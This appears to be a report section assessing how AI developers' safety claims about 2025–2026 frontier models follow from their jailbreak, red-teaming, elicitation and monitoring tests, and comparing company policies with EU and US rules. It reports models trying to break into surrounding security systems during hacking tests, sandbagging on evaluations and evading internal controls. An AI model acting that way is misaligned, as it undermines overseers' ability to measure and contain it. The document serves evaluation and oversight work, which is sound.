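In 2025, developers often followed strong test results with a reassuring conclusion and didn't explain how one led to the other. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which implies that they couldn't yet do so. Of the four biology tests it reported for its model o3, OpenAI described one as close to its ceiling, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why these results fell short of the danger level or what result would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in this area and published scores from six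 multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison.

Most of the problem is missing information. OpenAI's staff may have had good reasons for their conclusion, and publishing them might have settled the matter. DeepMind's hacking results were low enough to suggest that its model was safe, even though it hadn't said what a dangerous score would be. A company could also reasonably answer that a high score doesn't prove danger, because real attacks are longer and messier than the tests. But then it needs to say which result would show danger. If it can't, the test can't support the conclusion, and the problem is faulty inference rather than missing information.

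A few cases from the same year look more like wrong inferences. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but it thought Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities, so a weaker model could still be dangerous. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had also written that models were doing too well on one biology test for the test to rule anything out. It used the same test for its next models and reported only that they were below the threshold. METR raised a similar objection to the answer options in Anthropic's 2026 staff survey.

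Outsiders could sometimes compare a company's elicitation results with someone else's. On part of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic obtained a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had already obtained 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic replied that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. That may well be true, because different conditions could have made Anthropic's version harder. But the reply didn't explain the difference, so readers couldn't tell whether Anthropic had missed more than half of the model's ability. Critics picked all these examples for their faults, so the examples don't show how common such faults were.

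Kaur looked at the narrower question of whether company disclosures give enough information to calculate a failure rate. In a preliminary review of nine public documents, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and tests. None of the documents gave enough detail to tell how closely related the prompts were, which affects how much evidence a run with no failures provides.

The exact result appears to be the one in the 2023 model card for Claude 2. Four of 328 held-out prompts (1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%) led to at least one response that Anthropic judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. The rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one harmful response, to 1.2%, if all five responses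 to each were harmful. Customers would care about this rate because they receive individual responses. Nothing in the card is false, but including the number of harmful responses would have resolved the uncertainty.

Direct replies to these criticisms are scarce, but reporting has improved. Google DeepMind's rescored research test is one example. DeepMind now puts full evaluation results in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards. Anthropic set out its August 2026 risk report as a series of numbered claims, each with its own argument, followed by a list of ways the argument could fail. This makes it much easier for critics to identify weak steps, as METR did in its reviews.

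Anthropic has also become more open about the effect of safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Anthropic listed both in one table of results in September, and a footnote attributes Fable's lower score on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, to its cyber safeguards. According to paddo, the difference was 5.1 points on tasks unrelated to hacking. A reader of that table is unlikely to repeat the mistake that users made about Fable 5 in July. paddo also reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful break happened on the fallback model that takes over when the safeguards intervene. A robustness score for Fable 5.1 therefore partly measures a different model, so it is misleading as a measure of the weights, though appropriate for judging the product.

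### Three models from late 2026

Particular claims make it easier to judge how far the improvements go. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 appeared on 1 September. Two months later, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted and criticised the system card for their successors. OpenAI published a safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. The table compares some of the main claims with the tests behind them. CB-2 is Anthropic's threshold for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons.

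| Claim | Test behind it | Does the test fit the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" (Anthropic) | Ratings by experts, a team exercise and two biological design tasks | Right kind of test, but elicitation may have been imperfect |
| "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Internal and external attack testing | Yes, because it reports only the result of a search |
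| Mythos 5.1 is "our most robust model to date" on one hijacking benchmark (Anthropic) | The Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark | Yes, for that benchmark |
| Mythos 5.1 evaded controls in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" (Anthropic) | Monitoring of use inside the company | Yes, for internal use that the monitoring can read correctly |
| The threat from automated research is "not applicable" to Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Measures of research speed and comparisons with staff | The claim is stronger than the evidence |
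| Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2 (Mowshowitz) | Team exercises lasting 16 hours, among other tests | Right kind of test, but the score that would trigger the threshold is unclear |
| Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | A simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks | Yes, as an average over those tasks |

None of these claims rests on best-of-$k$ success cited for reliability, or on provoked misconduct cited as a usual tendency. For some dangerous skills, Anthropic did almost the reverse of the best-of-$k$ mistake by reporting average scores over repeated trials on two of its biology tests, although an attacker could keep the best attempt. This probably didn't change its conclusion. Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.58 on a test of practical virology knowledge, against 0.22 for experts, and passed Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 on both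 longer virology tasks. Anthropic therefore treats the model as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It says it can't be fully confident of this, but assuming a danger is present requires much less evidence than ruling it out.

The rule-out claim about new weapons is harder to assess. Anthropic used a helpful-only version for most of the work with human testers and gave it web search and research tools, which avoided the obvious form of the safeguards mismatch. But in one place the card describes all the evaluations in its risk section as tests of the final version of Mythos 5.1, and in another as tests of several versions, including an earlier helpful-only one. Anthropic also noticed that the helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed on harmful biology tasks, but believes this had no significant effect on its conclusions.

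A more important complication is that removing the model's refusals may have made it worse at the skills being measured. Anthropic argues that Mythos 5.1 can't replace a leading specialist because it has few new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement, misjudges how likely its plans are to work and makes errors that only experts catch. It also says that some of these problems may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version its testers used. If so, the normal version with a successful jailbreak might do better than the tests suggest. Anthropic saw some of the same problems in the normal version, so the effect may be small.

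The results with human testers were also closer to the threshold than a flat "does not cross" suggests. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams that included specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher than the other three, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With only five teams, this could easily be chance. The threshold is also about replacing world-leading experts, which these specialists were not. In the separate red-teaming exercise, no expert rated the model as equal to a world-leading expert, and one chemist found it no more useful than a textbook. The evidence supports "probably not yet" better than a firm "no", and Anthropic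 does write in its summary that it holds this judgement "with some uncertainty".

The claim about automated research goes furthest beyond its evidence. Anthropic's first reason is that "we do not observe a sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its progress. But in August its private central estimate was just below 2, and it had called a higher figure plausible. An estimate that close to the threshold can't show that a model is below it. Anthropic's other reason, that the model is not close to replacing its senior researchers, could still hold. Mowshowitz rejects the same decision for Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate that AI had made research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps 3 times.

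On biology, Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but repeats the complaint about the 2025 reports, that readers can't tell which score would have crossed it. In the results he quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another. Yet no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a pass mark, one reader can cite the first two results as evidence that the model crossed the threshold, and another can cite the third as evidence that it didn't. The teams also had significant trouble with the software and tools around the model. According to the card, these problems didn't necessarily come from the model's own limits, so a team with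 better tools might have scored higher.

OpenAI's claims about Astra mostly match what its tests can show. The company classed Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level in cybersecurity because the model found unknown flaws and built working exploits without step-by-step help. A few real successes are enough to show that a model can do something. The comparison of misalignment flags is an average over a stated set of tasks, and OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results show. But "half as many" flags doesn't show how common the behaviour is, because it could mean a fall from 2% to 1% or from two in a million to one in a million.

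OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that Astra resists those jailbreaks better than Sol. Quoting it to show that attackers can't get through is the fixed-prompt mistake, because 8.5% of the requests worked and an attacker only has to send those again.

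## What do laws and company policies require of each kind of test?

The largest AI developers publish policies on severe risks that follow much the same sequence. The developer describes a dangerous capability and sets a threshold for it. As long as the developer can rule out that a model has reached the threshold, capability tests are enough to justify release. Once it can't, it has to show that safeguards would prevent the harm even when someone attacks them. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shortly before it had to start justifying releases by its safeguards. OpenAI wrote then that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology.

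Developers usually start with the cheapest capability test. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can often clear a less advanced model by showing that it does worse on relevant benchmarks than a model already judged safe. If the developer can't show this, experts test whether the model has the skills that attackers need but lack. If it does, the developer may simulate much of an attack by having novices attempt a harmless version of the steps, with and without the model. Once a model crosses a threshold, some policies require specific safeguards, while others require a new assessment of the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

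Anthropic and OpenAI have both added safeguards without proof that a model was dangerous. If testers fail to get a model to do a dangerous task, but there is still an 11% chance that it can, a developer willing to tolerate only a 1% chance has to add safeguards even though the model probably can't do the task.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic made the change on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its threshold concerned models that could help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To release a model without stronger safeguards, Anthropic needed "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds", according to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its evaluators also had to match the effort they expected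 from potential adversaries.

Anthropic announced that it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, although it did not conclude that the model had. It had clearly ruled this out for all its earlier models. In one of its trials, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Opus 4 as people who had only the internet. People with a better plan would still have much to do before they had a weapon, but such a result makes it hard to argue that a model is "sufficiently far" from the threshold.

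The stricter rules, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), required any system open to the public to pass intensive red-teaming. Testers now had to find out whether people with realistic access and resources could consistently get dangerous help from the protected model. Anthropic added classifiers, separate models that block dangerous prompts and answers. It also paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks and tightened security around the model's weights.

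Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security part of these rules by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers it had to stop. The timing could suggest that it relaxed the requirement just before Opus 4 had to meet it. Anthropic explains that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. That is a good reason to put jailbreaks first, but a thief could also make an unguarded model widely available by publishing the weights.

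OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer. Under OpenAI's framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. Before the change, if a model stayed below preset scores on automated tests, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, could conclude that the model was not High and recommend no further action.

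OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the product as High. The product therefore needed "robust and effective safeguards" before release, along with stronger security. Staff had to list the ways the harm could happen, match each to safeguards, report how well these worked and assess the remaining risk. OpenAI trained the model to refuse, added monitors that checked its output, and had outside testers, including the UK's AISI, attack the safeguards. The company had begun preparing in June, as its models approached the High threshold.

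The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to judge a safeguarded model by rerunning the capability tests and checking whether the score had dropped. In 2025, OpenAI called this approach "flawed" and replaced it with a separate assessment of each safeguard. A low score might only reflect refusals, which an attacker can try to get around by rewording the questions.

### When ruling out becomes doubtful or impossible

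In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but found that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on subjective assessments (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its rules required a case about misaligned models only above the threshold. This was more cautious than relying on the staff survey that METR later criticised, and it let Anthropic start making the argument about safeguards before it had to.

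OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" capability, the level above High, in its model Astra. OpenAI had classified ChatGPT agent because it was uncertain about that model's capability, but by 1 September it had positive evidence about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser and ran commands on the computer.

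At this level, OpenAI required evidence on whether attackers could misuse Astra and whether Astra could cause harm by itself. Attack tests addressed the first question. For the second, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and watched whether they tried to break into the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of tests, and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but it covers only conditions meant to provoke this behavior.

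The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards the model needs. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls, but continued other work. It had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the first warning, still described the update as a plan. OpenAI described many new controls, including monitoring that used about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored, but the framework had no Critical standard that outsiders could use to check them.

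OpenAI has since moved towards requiring arguments about safeguards earlier. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as a long-term aim. By November, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

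Google restricted access in a similar situation. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public for the time being. Restricting access reduces the number of likely attackers but doesn't change what the model can do. A claim that the model is safe then depends partly on how well the developer screens its customers.

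### How the company policies compare

The table compares three companies' policies on four points. For Google DeepMind, it uses the September 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework and a change from September 2026.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, with no method specified | Approximate what the assumed attacker "could extract" | Suitable scaffolds and other aids |
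| Attacker in biology | Individuals and "relatively small teams"; for new weapons, well-funded teams | Novices for known threats; experts for new ones | People with low to medium resources, at the lower threshold |
| Adaptive tests of safeguards | Red-teaming and bounties for "continually assessing" jailbreaks | Red-teaming and bounties as possible evidence | An assessment of robustness, with the method left open |
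| Margin for improvement | No fixed margin; new risk report every three to six months | Results count as a "lower bound"; no fixed margin | Early-warning tests with alert levels; lower tiers added in 2026 |

OpenAI has the most detailed elicitation standard, and it is close to what a test for misuse needs. Evaluators should use the model's most capable settings, a version that rarely refuses and the best scaffolds available. They should also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to publish its weights. OpenAI treats any single result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because better methods may appear later.

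The standard is weaker on sandbagging. OpenAI proposes either using an elicitation method that overcomes it or estimating "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would score if it tried. Further training on the tested task is the most promising method, as the sandbagging experiments showed. An upper bound is much harder to justify, because evaluators would have to know how much ability the model was hiding.

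Anthropic has made its written elicitation standard less specific over time. Its 2023 policy included using 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold buffer, meaning a model should stay below the danger level even if Anthropic scaled it up by that much. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. It also admitted that the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the buffer, because nobody could make such predictions confidently. It replaced the 1% and sixfold figures with a requirement to match adversaries' expected efforts and estimate future improvements informally. The main text of the 2026 policy doesn't mention elicitation.

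Anthropic had good reasons to drop the numerical requirements. A team can spend 1% of compute on a poor method, and a buffer is of little use if nobody can measure it. The company also found that testing every three months led to rushed work, so it extended the interval to six months. But outsiders could check those requirements, and Anthropic had to report that it had missed some of them. Showing that a company has failed to make a "significant effort" is much harder. The 2024 requirement to match adversaries was a better compromise, because it set a standard without prescribing a technique that might become outdated.

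#### Robust against whom?

A complete robustness claim states how often an attack may succeed and what the attacker has to spend. If $A(B)$ is the set of contexts that an attacker with resources $B$ can reach, the claim is

$$\max_{c \in A(B)} p_{\text{harmful help}}(c) \le \varepsilon.$$

None of the three companies gives a value for $\varepsilon$, and their descriptions of $B$ vary a great deal.

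Anthropic comes closest to describing $B$. For known chemical and biological weapons, it recommends making a strong argument that ordinary individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. For new weapons, it recommends protection even against well-resourced groups. Its example is a programme with millions of dollars and scientists with recent doctorates from leading universities, and a tester could hire a comparable team.

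Anthropic also wants safeguards to be "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent". A trick that works one time in fifty, or stops working after an afternoon, wouldn't necessarily show that safeguards fail this standard. Like the focus on universal jailbreaks, the standard is better suited to guarding against weapons projects than against hacking.

OpenAI words its robustness claim more strongly, saying that malicious users "cannot use the model to cause the severe harm". Read literally, this covers all users and all attacks. Its framework suggests measuring what red-teamers achieve with given resources, but doesn't specify the resources or how much success is too much. The actual requirement is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The Safety Advisory Group advises on whether they do, and company leaders then decide.

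AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the 2025 version clearly better than the old one but objected that its safeguard sections generally don't specify a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The framework says its lists of safeguards are illustrative and that many of the techniques need more research, and it has staff set a target for each safeguard when they prepare a release. This is a reasonable way to choose safeguards, but it doesn't answer the objection, because OpenAI could set different targets for each model and still publish a maximum acceptable risk.

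The policies are also vague about adaptive testing. OpenAI lists automated and expert red-teaming among the evidence it might use, along with results from non-adaptive public benchmarks of known jailbreaks. It has done more than its policy requires. Before Astra's release, it checked that jailbreaks found in earlier tests no longer worked and started a new round of attacks.

Anthropic set itself the more precise goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic met this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September. This comparison helps to justify a claim about attackers like the hundreds of bounty participants. A state might still do better, as Anthropic recognised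 when it set the goal. Anthropic also judged for itself whether it had met the goal.

#### Warnings before the threshold

Google DeepMind builds a margin into its thresholds: its early-warning tests are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical capability level, so that the company has time to prepare safeguards. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google also added tiers that it tracks below some of its critical levels, including those for weapons and misalignment. The contents of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) list separate assessments for the critical and tracked levels, and a check for test awareness and deliberate underperformance.

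Like tests for precursor skills, these tiers give no warning if a model passes through them between two tests.

#### What a company does if it can't meet the standard

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this promise with plans for itself and separate recommendations for the whole industry. The descriptions of attackers above come mostly from the recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

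Critics can fairly call this weaker. Anthropic replies that if one careful company stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model but can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The reply is a serious argument against one company pausing alone, but a much less convincing reason for vague standards of evidence, because a company can report that a model fails a strict test and release it anyway.

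OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". The Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and carry out adversarial testing, and the Code specifies some of what this involves.

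The Code's elicitation requirements are stricter than those in Anthropic's current policy and similar to those in OpenAI's. Developers who sign it agree to minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, including sandbagging. They have to at least match what realistic attackers could elicit, and give the model the tools it would have in its expected use. They also agree to leave a safety margin in case elicitation falls short or attackers get around safeguards.

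The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks. Developers must assess whether the safeguards work as planned, how far people can circumvent them and how their effectiveness may change. This gives developers a reason to test adaptively, but the Code does not set an attacker's budget or an acceptable success rate for all models. Each developer describes its own risk scenarios, so one that assumes a weak attacker has an easier test to pass.

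These gaps have mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on such models. It can demand information, appoint experts to evaluate a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission may find poor elicitation easier to prove than poor robustness. Suppose a developer reports that a model solves 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and the Commission's experts get 60% from the same model with ordinary tools. The developer would struggle to argue that its elicitation had matched that of realistic attackers. If the experts find one jailbreak after six months of trying, they have disproved any claim that the safeguards are unbreakable, but the developer can still argue that safeguards that held that long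 were "sufficiently robust".

Some developers have criticised the Code as too strict. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Commission says that signing is optional and gives companies a simpler way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign still have to meet the Act's requirements and explain how they do so. Companies therefore don't have to adopt the Code's methods, but it remains unclear what counts as "sufficient", whether or not they sign.

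### Testing guidance and law in the United States

The main federal guidance on testing for misuse is voluntary. In January 2025, the standards agency NIST published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The draft advises developers to identify likely attackers, estimate how much a model would help them, have red teams try to get past the safeguards, and choose protections in proportion to the risk. The method is sound, but it leaves developers to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, so a company could follow it and still release a model that another company would consider too dangerous.

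CAISI, which is part of NIST, gives more specific advice on testing agents that attackers might hijack. It recommends developing new attacks for each system, repeating them, and reporting results for each harmful goal separately, which would prevent some of the most common errors in robustness testing. Like the broader draft, this advice doesn't set a pass mark.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must explain how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities and applies safeguards, but the law doesn't set a token budget for elicitation or a required level of resistance to jailbreaks. A developer with a vague framework therefore has fewer specific commitments it could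 break than one with a precise framework.

Companies may also keep their legal commitments separate from their broader policies. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. It then published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. Anthropic also addresses California's requirements in a separate compliance framework. Separate documents let the companies set voluntary goals without making them all legal duties, but a regulator may then be unable to enforce a promise about elicitation or red-teaming that appears only in the voluntary policy.
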